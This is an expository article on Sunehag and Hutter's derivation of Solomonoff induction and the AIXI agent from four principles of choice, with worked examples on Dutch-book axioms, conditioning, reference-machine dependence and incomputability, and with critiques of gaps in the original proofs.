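# Sunehag and Hutter's derivation of Solomonoff induction and AIXI from principles of choice

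## What the paper sets out to derive

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1960, is a theoretical method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. It considers every program that could have produced the symbols seen so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts each continuation according to the total weight of the programs that produce it. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends this idea to an agent that chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible in an unknown environment. Neither can be computed exactly, because no program can calculate the exact weights in finite time. Their defenders treat them as ideals that practical methods can approximate.

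In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011), Sunehag and Hutter tried to justify Solomonoff induction and AIXI by deriving them from four demands on how an agent behaves: computability, rationality, indifference and time consistency. They posted the paper on arXiv in November 2011, for a conference in Solomonoff's memory that opened in Melbourne at the end of that month. Springer published it in 2013 in the conference volume, *Algorithmic probability and friends*. They refer readers to their companion paper, *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011), for a full treatment of the rationality demand.

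### Solomonoff induction

The definition starts from a reference machine, a universal Turing machine that the theorist fixes in advance and on which all programs run. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, has only a tape, a head that reads and writes, and a finite set of rules. Solomonoff induction needs a "monotone" version, which reads its input in one direction from one tape, writes its output in one direction on another, and can't change a symbol once it has written it. A program is a finite string of bits on the input tape. "Universal" means that the reference machine can imitate every other monotone machine. For each one, there is a fixed string of bits that, placed in front of any program for that machine, makes the reference machine print the same output.

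Now take a string x of observed bits. Many programs make the reference machine print x, and some of them go on to print more. The Solomonoff prior adds up their weights:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A prior is the set of weights that an agent gives to the possibilities before it has observed anything. A program is minimal if cutting any bits off its end would stop it from printing x. Sunehag and Hutter leave "minimal" out of their formula, but Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, and Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, include it. Without it, the sum would be infinite, because if a program of length n prints x, then so do both of its one-bit extensions and all four of its two-bit extensions, and the extensions at each extra bit of length would add another 2^(−n) in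 total. With only minimal programs in the sum, M(x) can also be read as the chance that the machine prints something beginning with x when a fair coin supplies the input bits.

Suppose, for example, that exactly three minimal programs of some machine print an output beginning with 00, one three bits long and the other two five bits long. Then M(00) = 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 6/32. Suppose also that the three-bit program next prints 0, one five-bit program next prints 1, and the other runs forever without printing anything more. Then M(000) = 4/32 and M(001) = 1/32, which add up to 5/32, less than M(00).

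A semimeasure is like an ordinary probability measure, except that the continuations of a string x may together weigh less than x. The Solomonoff prior is a semimeasure because some programs stop printing. The missing weight equals the chance that random input makes the machine print x and then nothing more, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains in its background section.

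Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can determine which programs lose weight in this way, so the silent programs can't be removed beforehand. They say the loss can be read either as a chance that the sequence ends at that point or as a defect in the predictor. Neth considers the gap a problem for anyone who wants the prior to represent rational belief, because an agent whose weights break the laws of probability can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. The usual repair is to rescale the weights of the continuations at every step so that none is lost.

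To predict the bit after x, the agent gives 0 the weight M(x0)/M(x) and 1 the weight M(x1)/M(x). In the invented case these are 4/6 and 1/6, with the remaining 1/6 for the possibility that no further bit appears, so the agent predicts 0. If some mistakes are worse than others, the agent makes the prediction with the lowest expected loss, which need not be the most likely outcome. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a patient with a 10 per cent chance of cancer, where the loss is 1 for overlooking a cancer and 0.01 for treating a healthy patient. Predicting cancer has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and predicting health has one of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so cancer is the better prediction.

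### AIXI

AIXI has a harder problem, because its actions affect what it perceives. At each step it sends an action to its environment, which returns a perception (in the usual version, an observation and a reward). Sunehag and Hutter assume the environment is also a program, one that reads actions and prints perceptions. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history of actions and perceptions.

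Write R(i,j) for the total reward that policy i earns in environment j, and p(j) for the weight that the agent gives to environment j. The rule is then:

choose the policy i that maximises Σⱼ p(j) R(i,j).

AIXI is the agent that follows this rule with a Solomonoff-style prior over environments as its p(j). Suppose there are only two environments, with weights 3/4 and 1/4. A policy that earns 4 in the first environment and 0 in the second scores 3, while a policy that earns 2 in the first and 8 in the second scores 3.5. The agent picks the second policy, even though the first does better in the more likely environment.

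The same formula covers prediction if i is the program the agent guesses, j is the program that produces the sequence, and R(i,j) is the agent's reward for the guess. Sunehag and Hutter can therefore develop their argument for prediction first and then extend it to action.

### The older justification

The usual case for Solomonoff induction draws on a line of philosophers and mathematicians, and Rathmanner and Hutter presented it at length in May 2011, half a year before the four principles appeared. It begins with the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus, who held that one should keep every theory that fits the observations. On its own this advice is useless, because someone who gave all such theories equal credit would learn nothing from a watch. A watch that shows one o'clock fits the theory that it is one o'clock, but also the theory that it is three o'clock and the watch is two hours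 slow.

William of Occam's razor is the principle of favouring the simpler theory, which requires a measure of simplicity. If explanations are treated as programs for a Turing machine, the simplicity of a thing can be measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. A few characters of code can print a thousand 9s, whereas a program for a thousand random digits has to contain the digits. Rathmanner and Hutter give an explanation of complexity K the weight 2^(−K), so simpler explanations get more weight, but every computable explanation keeps some, as Epicurus asked.

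Bayes's rule updates the weight of each explanation by multiplying it by the probability that the explanation gave to what happened, and then rescaling the results. A program without randomness gives an observation a probability of either one or zero, so for such programs "conditioning" means removing those that the observation contradicts and rescaling the weights of the rest.

The argument is attractive, but it assumes a lot about the agent's internal workings: that it holds weighted beliefs, that the weights obey the laws of probability, and that it revises them by Bayes's rule. For the laws of probability, Rathmanner and Hutter rely on an argument that Richard Cox published in 1946, which puts conditions directly on degrees of belief. In their companion paper, Sunehag and Hutter report that later authors found that Cox's proof lacked rigour and that his theorem was false as stated. The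 preference for simplicity also rests partly on an appeal to common sense, although Rathmanner and Hutter sketch a way to derive it by treating all programs of a given length alike.

### Demands on behaviour alone

Sunehag and Hutter impose requirements only on what the agent does, so its beliefs and the way it updates them must be derived rather than assumed. They place this approach in the tradition of Leonard Savage, who in 1954 derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. Unlike Savage, they take the rewards as given and derive only the probabilities.

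The set-up is a guessing game in which a program hidden from the agent runs on the reference machine and produces a sequence of bits. The agent receives the bits one at a time and must respond with a program of its own. The output of that program has to agree with all the bits so far, and whatever it prints beyond them counts as the agent's prediction. The agent earns the reward R(i,j) if it chooses program i when program j is the true one. For convenience, Sunehag and Hutter assume that, for each i, the rewards tend to zero as j runs through the list of all programs, but they add that this assumption is not strictly necessary.

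The agent must submit a single program, but it can still weigh up all programs before choosing one. For example, it can use a weighted mixture of a million programs to decide which bits to predict, then submit any program that prints those bits. If the table rewards only correct bits, the program is just a way of writing down the prediction. A table can also reward naming the right program, which makes the task closer to finding an explanation than to forecasting.

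Informally, the four principles are these:

1. Computability: to guess how a sequence continues, the agent must choose a program for the reference machine that produces the predicted bits.
2. Rationality: the agent's choices must depend on the reward table in a consistent way.
3. Indifference: before any bits have arrived, the choice between programs may depend only on their lengths and on the rewards.
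4. Time consistency: a new bit must not change the agent's choice if the chosen program predicted that bit and the rewards still concern the same bits.

Sunehag and Hutter mention neither Epicurus nor Occam, and they leave readers to compare their principles with the older maxims. Computability plays the role of Turing's contribution by making programs the alternatives. Time consistency replaces Bayes's rule, because they derive conditioning from it. Rationality matches none of the maxims, but it serves the purpose Cox's argument was meant to serve, because they prove from it that a consistent chooser acts as if it had probabilities.

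Indifference corresponds to both Epicurus's and Occam's principles, but this is the loosest of the matches. Rathmanner and Hutter describe the ordinary principle of indifference, which gives all hypotheses equal weight, as a numerical form of Epicurus's maxim. Sunehag and Hutter apply indifference to the successive bits of a program rather than to whole hypotheses, which leads to a preference for short programs. The informal wording does not imply this preference. An agent that preferred long programs would also be choosing by length and reward alone, so the preference for short ones has to come from the formal definition.

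Sunehag and Hutter claim that dropping any of the four principles would lose "the complete specification of a procedure". They give a brief example for each principle except computability, which they consider part of the task they set the agent. Without rationality, they write, an agent could always choose the same program, for instance a very short one. The set-up rules out programs that the data have refuted, so the example works best if the agent instead always submits the shortest program not yet refuted. This agent satisfies the other three principles as informally worded, but no reward table would ever change its choice. Without indifference, the agent could begin with any prior, including one that almost rules out the truth. Without time consistency, it could begin with the Solomonoff prior and, partway through the sequence, start choosing as if it had begun with a different one.

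## From consistent choices to probabilities and updating

Sunehag and Hutter use "rationality" to mean internal consistency, which they test with bets. A bet is one row of the reward table, with a reward for each program that might be the true one. The agent can accept the bet, reject it and receive nothing, or be indifferent, in which case the bet counts as both acceptable and rejectable.

### The axioms and the theorem

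They impose three axioms:

1. Symmetry: a bet is acceptable exactly when the same bet with every sign reversed is rejectable.
2. Addition and scaling: if two bets are acceptable, so is any sum of non-negative multiples of them.
3. Sure gains: a bet that cannot lose is acceptable, and a bet that wins under every program is not rejectable.

From these principles, Sunehag and Hutter derive a number pⱼ ≥ 0 for each program, and the numbers have a finite total. The agent accepts a bet r if Σⱼ pⱼ rⱼ is positive and rejects it if the sum is negative. If the sum is zero, the agent may do either. Dividing the numbers by their total turns them into probabilities.

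Suppose an agent assigns two programs the probabilities p = (0.3, 0.7). The bet (3, −1) gives a reward of 3 if the first program is true and −1 if the second is. Its expected reward is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so the agent accepts it. The agent refuses the bet (2, −1), because its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. If bets are plotted as points, a straight line through (0, 0) and (7, −3) separates those the agent accepts from those it rejects. An observer who didn't know the agent's beliefs could find this line by offering (x, −1) with increasing x. The agent would switch from refusing to accepting at x = 7/3, which shows that it treats the second program as 7/3 times as likely as the first. With three programs the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent.

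For finitely many programs, the proof first shows that the acceptable and rejectable regions meet only along their borders. If some bet lay strictly inside both, then by symmetry its reverse would too, and by addition so would the zero bet and every bet close to it. Scaling those up would make every bet acceptable, even certain losses, which the other axioms rule out. Addition and scaling also make both regions convex (the straight line between two points of a region stays inside it), so a hyperplane separates them. Its coefficients are the weights pⱼ, and none is negative because the agent accepts every bet that cannot lose.

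Without the addition requirement, an agent can satisfy symmetry, scaling and sure gains and still accept bets that together guarantee a loss. One example is an agent that accepts a bet whenever the bet's best and worst rewards add up to at least zero. With three programs, it accepts (3, −2, −2), (−2, 3, −2) and (−2, −2, 3), which together lose 1 whichever program is true.

Sunehag and Hutter extend the account from bets to choices by letting the agent prefer one option to another if it would accept the difference between their rows as a bet. If option A gives rewards (5, 0) and option B gives (2, 1), the difference is (3, −1). The agent with weights (0.3, 0.7) values this bet at 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2, which is positive, so it takes A. In general, it takes the option with the highest expected reward.

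### What the axioms take for granted

The agent must have an opinion on every bet. A cautious agent that accepted only bets that cannot lose would turn down both (3, −1) and its opposite, (−3, 1). Nobody could exploit this agent, but it breaks symmetry. In *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Howson (1993) considers it almost certainly false that people have a single fair price for every bet, except in rather narrow betting situations, and describes a more realistic model in which they have a range of prices. In their companion paper, Sunehag and Hutter grant that an agent with only one task may not need probabilities. To order a pizza, for example, it is enough to think one company more likely than another to arrive on time. An agent needs numerical probabilities only if it must be ready for any reward table.

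The rewards must also be measured in utility, meaning how much the agent values an outcome, because the value of money does not add up in the way the axioms require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person with four dollars who needs two for the bus. This person might take either of two wagers that cost two dollars each, but not both.

The standard method for obtaining utilities, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, infers them from preferences between lotteries with known chances. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified when an agent's goals are equivalent to maximising a sum of rewards, each depending only on the latest step. The agent's preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) and a fifth about how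 an extra first step changes the comparison between two histories. Anyone who obtains the reward table this way has therefore used known probabilities and a second set of consistency axioms before Sunehag and Hutter's argument begins.

Sunehag and Hutter's approach is closest to that of Bruno de Finetti. In 1937 he identified a person's degree of belief in a statement with the price, as a fraction of the stake, at which the person would take either side of a bet on it. If these prices break the laws of probability, an opponent can assemble a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, on which the person is certain to lose. Frank Ramsey had already mentioned this danger in passing, but his main result derived degrees of belief from preferences between options. Savage's axioms assume less, because they do not presuppose utilities. Sunehag and Hutter add a geometric treatment that they extend to infinitely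 many possibilities.

### Infinitely many programs

The finite theorem is enough for predicting a fixed number of bits, h, because there are only 2^h strings of that length and one further outcome can cover programs that stop too early. An agent that bets on which program is true needs more than the finite theorem, because there are infinitely many programs.

Here Sunehag and Hutter use their assumption that the rewards in each bet shrink to zero along the list. They measure the distance between two bets by the largest difference between their rewards at the same position in the list, and then repeat the finite argument, which uses the interiors of the two regions. A bet is in the interior of the acceptable region if every sufficiently small change leaves it acceptable. They show that the interiors do not overlap, then separate them with the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result about infinite-dimensional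 spaces.

However, the interiors can be empty. The bet (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) wins under every program, but lowering its thousandth reward by 0.002 turns that reward into a loss. Any fixed change, however small, is larger than all the rewards far enough along the list, so it can turn them all into losses. If an agent cares only about what happens far along the list, arbitrarily small changes can make any of its acceptable bets unacceptable, so there are no interiors to separate.

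Such an agent exists. Sort all sets of places on the list into "large" and "small" so that:

- of any set and its complement, exactly one is large;
- the overlap of two large sets is large;
- any set that contains a large set is large;
- every finite set is small.

Mathematicians call the collection of large sets a nonprincipal ultrafilter. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, guarantees that one exists, although nobody can write it out in full. A bet counts as acceptable if it pays at least zero on a large set of places, and rejectable if it pays at most zero on a large set of places.

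This agent satisfies all three axioms. Reversing the signs of a bet swaps the two conditions. If two bets each pay at least zero on a large set, their sum pays at least zero on the overlap, which is also large. If a bet wins everywhere, the set of outcomes where it pays zero or less is empty. The empty set is small, so the bet is not rejectable.

Yet no program can have a positive weight. If the fifth program had one, a bet that loses 1 if that program is true and pays nothing otherwise would have a negative expected reward. But the agent finds this bet acceptable, because it pays at least zero at all places but one. The same argument applies to every other program. Setting all the weights to zero does satisfy the wording of the theorem, since every expected reward is then zero, but such weights don't determine any of the agent's choices. The agent would even accept a bet that loses a million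 if the true program is among the first billion and pays 1/j if it is at a later place j. Nobody could build this agent, but that doesn't rescue the theorem, because the rationality axioms don't require computable choices and Solomonoff induction isn't computable either.

One more axiom rules out the ultrafilter agent by requiring that if a sequence of acceptable bets approaches a limit, the limit is acceptable too. The agent accepts (−1, 0, 0, …), then (−1, −1/2, 0, …), then (−1, −1/2, −1/3, 0, …) and so on, but it rejects the limit, which loses under every program.

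With this axiom, the proof no longer needs interiors. The acceptable bets form a closed convex set that leaves out at least one bet, so the Hahn–Banach theorem gives a hyperplane separating that bet from the set. The hyperplane's weights are non-negative, have a finite sum, and include at least one positive weight. Every acceptable bet has an expected reward of at least zero. A bet with a positive expected reward must be acceptable, because its reverse has a negative expected reward and so is not acceptable.

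A weaker condition would also be enough, namely that there is at least one bet the agent would still refuse after any sufficiently small change to the bet's rewards. Either repair is mild, and continuity is already one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms listed in the companion paper. But the axiom about limits is less clearly a requirement on behaviour than the other three, because no finite record of choices could show that an agent had violated it.

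### Countable and finite additivity

In the companion paper, Sunehag and Hutter also consider bets whose rewards stay within some bound but need not shrink. The required interiors then exist, because the bet (1, 1, 1, …) still wins everywhere after any change smaller than 1. The separation works, but the agent's valuation of bets may no longer be a weighted sum over programs.

Beliefs are countably additive if the weight of any set of programs, even an infinite one, is the sum of its members' weights. They are only finitely additive if this rule holds for finite sets but can fail for infinite ones. For example, an agent might value each bet at the limit of its rewards along an infinite list of programs, using a Banach limit for bets whose rewards don't converge. It then gives each program a weight of zero but the whole list a weight of one. It accepts a bet that loses 1,000 on each of the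 first million programs and wins 1 on all the rest.

Sunehag and Hutter conclude that shrinking rewards lead to countably additive beliefs, while bounded rewards lead only to finitely additive ones. The conclusion about shrinking rewards relies on the proof with the gap, so it needs the same repair. They also describe larger spaces of bets, which include all the bounded ones, where beliefs are again countably additive if the weights fall fast enough along the list.

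De Finetti and Savage both declined to make countable additivity a requirement of rationality. Requiring it rules out spreading belief evenly over an infinite list, because equal positive weights would add up to infinity and zero weights would add up to zero. Sunehag and Hutter still need it, because their rule for choosing is a sum over programs.

For bounded bets they recover it with a condition they call monotonicity. An agent is monotone if, for every bet, its decisions about versions cut off after j places, with zeros from there on, eventually all match its decision about the whole bet as j grows. Read literally, this condition is too strong. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the cut-off versions of the bet (1, −3, 3, −3, 3, …) have expected rewards of 1/2, −1/4, 1/8, −1/16 and so on, so the agent alternates between accepting and rejecting them forever. Such a bet exists whenever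 infinitely many programs have positive weight, so the condition excludes the agents it was meant to describe. It works if limits of acceptable bets are acceptable and the condition exempts bets about which the agent is indifferent. The bet above is exempt because its total expected reward is zero. The Banach-limit agent still fails the condition because it wants the bet (1, 1, 1, …) but is indifferent to every cut-off version.

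Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the infinite case in an appendix. The axiom of sure gains there covers only bets that win under every program, and no longer those that merely cannot lose. They added no axiom about limits, and they kept both the proof by interiors and the definition of monotonicity. Since the new axioms ask for less than the old ones, the ultrafilter agent satisfies them as well. (The main text of the article also offers looser axioms that permit optimism.)

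### Time consistency and conditioning

Rationality constrains the agent's choices at one moment, and time consistency is meant to connect its choices from one bit to the next.

In Sunehag and Hutter's formal definition of time-consistency, the agent guesses the next h + 1 bits and then sees the first of them. If it guessed that bit correctly, it must keep the rest of its guess when given the same reward table restricted to the strings that begin with that bit. They claim that a time-consistent agent that starts by minimising expected loss under some weights must update those weights by conditioning. To prove this, they state that any change in the relative weights of two remaining strings "obviously contradicts time-consistency".

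Taken literally, the definition conflicts with conditioning itself. Suppose the agent must guess two bits and has these weights and rewards, with nothing for any other guess:

| True string | Weight | Reward for guessing 00 | Reward for guessing 01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The expected reward is 0.7 for guessing 00 and 0.3 for guessing 01, so the agent guesses 00. Suppose the first bit is then revealed to be 0. Conditioning on this removes 10 and rescales the other weights to 0.4 for 00 and 0.6 for 01, so 01 is now the better guess. A sensible agent switches to 01 even though 00 is still possible, because most of the expected reward for guessing 00 came from the possibility that the string was 10.

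No other way of updating would help. If the table instead gives the reward for the true string 10 to the guess 01, the agent begins by guessing 01, with an expected reward of 0.8 against 0.2. After a first bit of 0, the remaining parts of the two tables are identical, but the definition requires the agent to stay with 00 under the old table and with 01 under the new one. A large enough reward on the refuted string creates the same conflict for any agent that was not certain of the first bit. The theorem then holds only vacuously for such agents, because none of them meets its conditions.

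The remedy is in the companion paper's definition of conditioning. Suppose an agent has weights for the results of a pair of horse races, and the first race is over. To decide whether the agent should accept a bet on the second race, Sunehag and Hutter extend the bet to cover both races, so that it pays nothing for any pair of results the first race has ruled out, and then evaluate it with the original weights. Time consistency needs the same restriction. The agent should be required to keep its guess only if the table gives every guess a payoff of zero when the true string is one that the new bit rules out.

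A bet between two strings completes the proof. Suppose y and z both begin with the observed bit, and a correct guess of y pays a, a correct guess of z pays b, and everything else pays nothing. Before the observation, the agent prefers to guess y if a times the weight of y exceeds b times the weight of z. Afterwards it makes the same comparison with its new weights. If the ratio between the two weights had changed, some choice of a and b would make the agent switch its guess. For instance, suppose a correct guess of 00 pays 1.2 and a correct guess of 01 pays 1. With weights of 0.2 and 0.3, the agent guesses 01, because 0.3 exceeds 0.24. If both weights then became 0.5, it would guess 00, because 0.6 exceeds 0.5. Time consistency forbids this switch, so the ratios between the surviving strings cannot change, which means the agent must update by conditioning.

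Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires this much. The usual argument that it does comes from David Lewis. Suppose the agent announces that after a first bit of 0 it will give 00 a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.4. A bookmaker pays the agent 0.4 for a promise to pay 1 if the string is 00, and the agent must refund the 0.4 if the first bit is 1. The bookmaker also sells the agent, for 0.05, a side bet that pays 0.1 if the first bit is 0. The agent considers both deals fair by its present weights. If the first bit is 1, the agent refunds the 0.4 and loses the 0.05 it paid for the side bet. If the first bit is 0, the agent buys back its promise at the new price of 0.5, which is 0.1 more than it received. The side bet's payout covers that 0.1, so the agent again loses 0.05.

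Howson replies that the agent holds the two prices at different times, and that changing one's mind is not a contradiction. The argument also depends on the announcement, since a bookmaker has no such strategy against someone who departs from conditioning without having planned to (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Huttegger (2017), in *Radical Probabilism*, counts this kind of consistency over time as one of the two main aspects of Bayesian rational learning. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, cites Howson and Huttegger for opposite views on whether updating by conditioning is a core principle of Bayesianism.

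The disagreement makes little practical difference in the guessing game. Howson accepts that an ideal reasoner would condition as long as the news is not about the reasoner's own beliefs, and the bits of a sequence normally are not. It matters more for the status of time consistency as a principle. In its repaired form, time consistency requires the agent to decide after the observation as it would have decided beforehand on bets that are cancelled if the other outcome occurs. This is very nearly conditioning, described in terms of behaviour. Someone who shares Howson's doubts about conditioning would therefore have the same doubts about time consistency, and Sunehag and Hutter list it as a separate principle rather than deriving it from rationality.

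In the tradition that Sterkenburg traces to Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, rationality requires only that people hold coherent beliefs and update them by conditioning. Each person is free to choose their own starting weights.

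## From programs and indifference to the Solomonoff prior

Sunehag and Hutter use computability to decide what the agent assigns starting weights to, and indifference to decide how large each weight is, rather than leaving these choices to the agent.

The computability principle requires only that the agent answer with a program. The agent could still believe that coin tosses produce the bits and submit a program as its best guess. Sunehag and Hutter restrict the possible truths to programs separately, by assuming in their description of the game that a program generates the sequence.

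### An even split at every bit

Suppose a bet has two possible outcomes and pays R₁ for one and R₂ for the other. Formally, an agent is indifferent between the outcomes if it accepts the bet whenever R₁ + R₂ is positive. An agent that maximises expected reward does this only if it gives each outcome a probability of 1/2.

With more than two outcomes, someone has to decide where to split the probability evenly. Sunehag and Hutter imagine a closed box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. In one code, the first digit separates vegetables (0) from fruit (1), and a second digit separates apples (10) from oranges (11). Splitting evenly at each digit gives the carrot probability 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. In another code, each of the three has its own letter and gets probability 1/3. If a bet wins 3 on a carrot and loses 2 on either fruit, an agent using the first code expects to gain 1/2 and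 accepts, while an agent using the second expects to lose 1/3 and refuses.

The classic objection to the principle of indifference is that the probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Sunehag and Hutter accept this dependence, treating the code as given and asking the agent to be indifferent relative to it.

Sunehag and Hutter's general rule applies to prefix-free codes, in which no code word is the beginning of another. Each even split halves the weight, so a code word of n bits gets weight 2^(−n). The weights sum to at most 1, because a series of coin tosses can begin with at most one of the code words. If several code words stand for the same thing, that thing gets the sum of their weights.

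The base 2 in the weights 2^(−length) comes from the even split at each bit. The informal principle, that the first choice depends only on length and rewards, would also allow weights of 3^(−length). In the fruit code, these would be 1/3, 1/9 and 1/9, which rescale to 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. An agent with these weights considers only length, but it violates the formal definition because it favours vegetables over fruit at the first digit.

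### From codes to the theorem

The next step is to use the reference machine as the code, so that each program is a code word for its own output. An invented machine with only four programs shows how this works, although it is far from universal:

| Program | Weight | Output | Output after reassignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0000 | 0101 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 0101 | 0011 |
| 110 | 1/8 | 0011 | 0000 |
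| 111 | 1/8 | 1111 | 1111 |

Suppose the machine has its original outputs and the first bit is 0. Conditioning removes 1111 and leaves outputs with a total weight of 7/8. Of these, 0000 and 0011 have 0 as their second bit, and their combined weight is 5/8. The agent therefore assigns probability (5/8)/(7/8) = 5/7 to a second 0.

Sunehag and Hutter prove that the same procedure on a universal machine yields the Solomonoff prior. They fix a number of bits, h, and treat every program that prints at least h bits as a code word for the first h bits of its output. Adding up the weights of the programs for each string gives the formula for the Solomonoff prior, and repeating this for every h covers strings of all lengths.

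As written, the proof violates the prefix-free condition because it counts extended programs as well as minimal ones. Counting only the minimal programs fixes this, since none of them is a prefix of another.

Programs that print nothing cause a subtler difficulty. Suppose that on some machine 0 and 10 print long outputs, while any input that begins with 11 prints nothing. The two working programs have weights 1/2 and 1/4. But Sunehag and Hutter restrict the game to programs that print at least h bits, so the agent can rule out the inputs that print nothing, and the rescaled weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The agent now considers a program that begins with 0 twice as likely as one that begins with 1, instead of equally likely. Every universal machine has inputs that print nothing, so the theorem holds only if the agent makes its even splits before ruling them out, or treats printing nothing as a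 possible outcome.

Sunehag and Hutter also remark that counting only the shortest program for each output would change the weights by at most a constant factor. This is true for machines that print one finite string and halt, the kind Müller discusses in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. As Sterkenburg points out, it is false for monotone machines, because no constant works for strings of every length.

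Another drawback of counting only the shortest programs is that the odds on the first bit can depend on how many bits we consider. On the four-program machine, the shortest program whose output begins with 0 has weight 1/2 and the shortest whose output begins with 1 has weight 1/8, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of 0. If we consider the first two bits, the weights are 1/2 for 00, 1/4 for 01 and 1/8 for 11, so the odds that the first bit is 0 become 6 to 1. Counting all the programs gives 7 to 1 in both cases. The theorem uses the full sum, so the mistaken remark doesn't affect it.

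### The choice of reference machine

The last column of the table reassigns the outputs but keeps the same programs and weights. After a first bit of 0, the outputs that continue with 0 now have weight 3/8 out of the remaining 7/8, so the probability of a second 0 falls from 5/7 to 3/7. If two agents try to guess the next bit, the one using the original machine will guess 0 and the one using the reassigned machine will guess 1, although both follow all four principles and have seen the same data.

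Universal machines have the same problem. Neth compares a natural machine, on which an endless run of zeros has a short program, with a "gruesome" one, on which a run of zeros followed by ones has a shorter program than endless zeros. The name alludes to Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise. Which string counts as simpler depends on which operations the machine's language treats as basic.

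A gruesome universal machine can make an agent predict badly for a long time. Suppose the input 0 prints ten zeros and then ones forever, 10 prints eleven zeros and then ones, 110 prints twelve zeros and then ones, and so on, for a thousand programs. After a thousand 1s, the machine runs the rest of its input on an ordinary universal machine, so the gruesome machine is also universal. Suppose the true sequence is all zeros. After ten zeros, the first program has at least half the remaining weight and predicts a 1. When another 0 refutes it, the second program has at least half the remaining weight and also predicts a 1. The agent makes a thousand wrong predictions in a row before it starts to predict sensibly.

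None of the four principles excludes this machine, or even requires a universal one. Sunehag and Hutter defend universal machines by a property called dominance: a dominant prior is at least a fixed positive multiple of every other prior in its class. To see why the Solomonoff prior has it, let U be the universal machine, T any other machine, and i the interpreter, the prefix that makes U imitate T. Adding i to a program for T multiplies the program's weight by 2^(−length(i)). Hence, for every string x,

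M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−length(i)) · M_T(x).

If the interpreter is 100 bits long, the agent gives every string at least 2^(−100) times the weight it would have had on T. This fraction is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as the string grows.

Dominance limits how often the agent can be wrong. If a program of length L prints the true sequence, the prior gives every beginning of that sequence a weight of at least 2^(−L). The agent bets on the heavier of the two possible next bits. When it loses, the bit that occurred had at most half the weight, so the weight of the string so far falls by at least half. This can happen at most L times. On another machine, the limit is at most L plus the length of an interpreter. An agent using the gruesome machine also stays within its limit, because that machine's program for all zeros is over a thousand bits long.

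The weight the Solomonoff prior gives to the correct next bit tends to 1 on every computable sequence. If a computable random process generates the data, Solomonoff predictors for different machines almost surely approach the same probabilities. Neth calls appealing to this result the convergence reply.

But these guarantees don't bound how long the agent takes to recover from a bad choice of machine. Sterkenburg explains that it matters whether the machines or the sequence is chosen first. If two machines are chosen first, the difference per bit between the complexities they assign to a sequence vanishes as the sequence grows. Someone predicting the next bit from a finite record already has the sequence, though, and the ratio between the weights that two machines give it can then be arbitrarily large or small.

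Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that one can lengthen a sequence by putting prior knowledge, even all of science, in front of it. This helps if the machine has a few odd programs, because a long record will rule them out, but not if the machine was designed around the whole record. There is also no fixed length beyond which the choice stops mattering for every machine.

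### Whether indifference does any work

Sterkenburg objects that one could drop the even split without changing the class of priors. For example, giving each 0 in a program a weight of 2/3 and each 1 a weight of 1/3 would raise the probability of a second 0 on the four-program machine from 5/7 to 10/13. But for every prior that a universal machine gives with even splits, some other universal machine gives exactly the same prior with these uneven ones. The same holds for any computable weighting of the input bits that gives no single infinite input a positive weight.

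Under an uneven weighting, programs of equal length can have different weights, and a longer program can outweigh a shorter one. Sterkenburg concludes that neither indifference nor simplicity explains why these priors predict well. The proofs of their reliability use only dominance, a property that all these priors share.

Sunehag and Hutter fix the reference machine first, and on a fixed machine the even split selects one prior out of many. So in that setting, their claim that indifference completes the specification of a procedure holds. But a preference for even splits is no better justified than the choice of machine, since changing the machine can undo the effect of changing the split. Indifference is not needed to explain why the agent predicts well.

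### A method that no program can carry out

Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic shows why the Solomonoff predictor can't be computable. For any computable predictor, there is a program that contains a copy of it, computes its prediction at each step, and prints the other bit. The program's output is a computable sequence on which the predictor is wrong every time. The Solomonoff predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on any computable sequence, so no program can compute it.

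The first principle requires the agent to answer with a program, yet no program could choose all the agent's answers. These facts are consistent, since every finite prediction has some program that prints it, but they show how little the principle demands of the agent. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish, who quipped that nature, as far as he knew, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Sunehag and Hutter reverse this, making nature computable and the statistician incomputable.

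The usual reply is that the ideal can be approximated. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add the weight of each one that prints x, so its estimate of M(x) rises towards the true value. Predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such estimates and can rise or fall as the computation continues. The user also has to decide when to stop the computation. If a program makes that decision, the whole method is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it.

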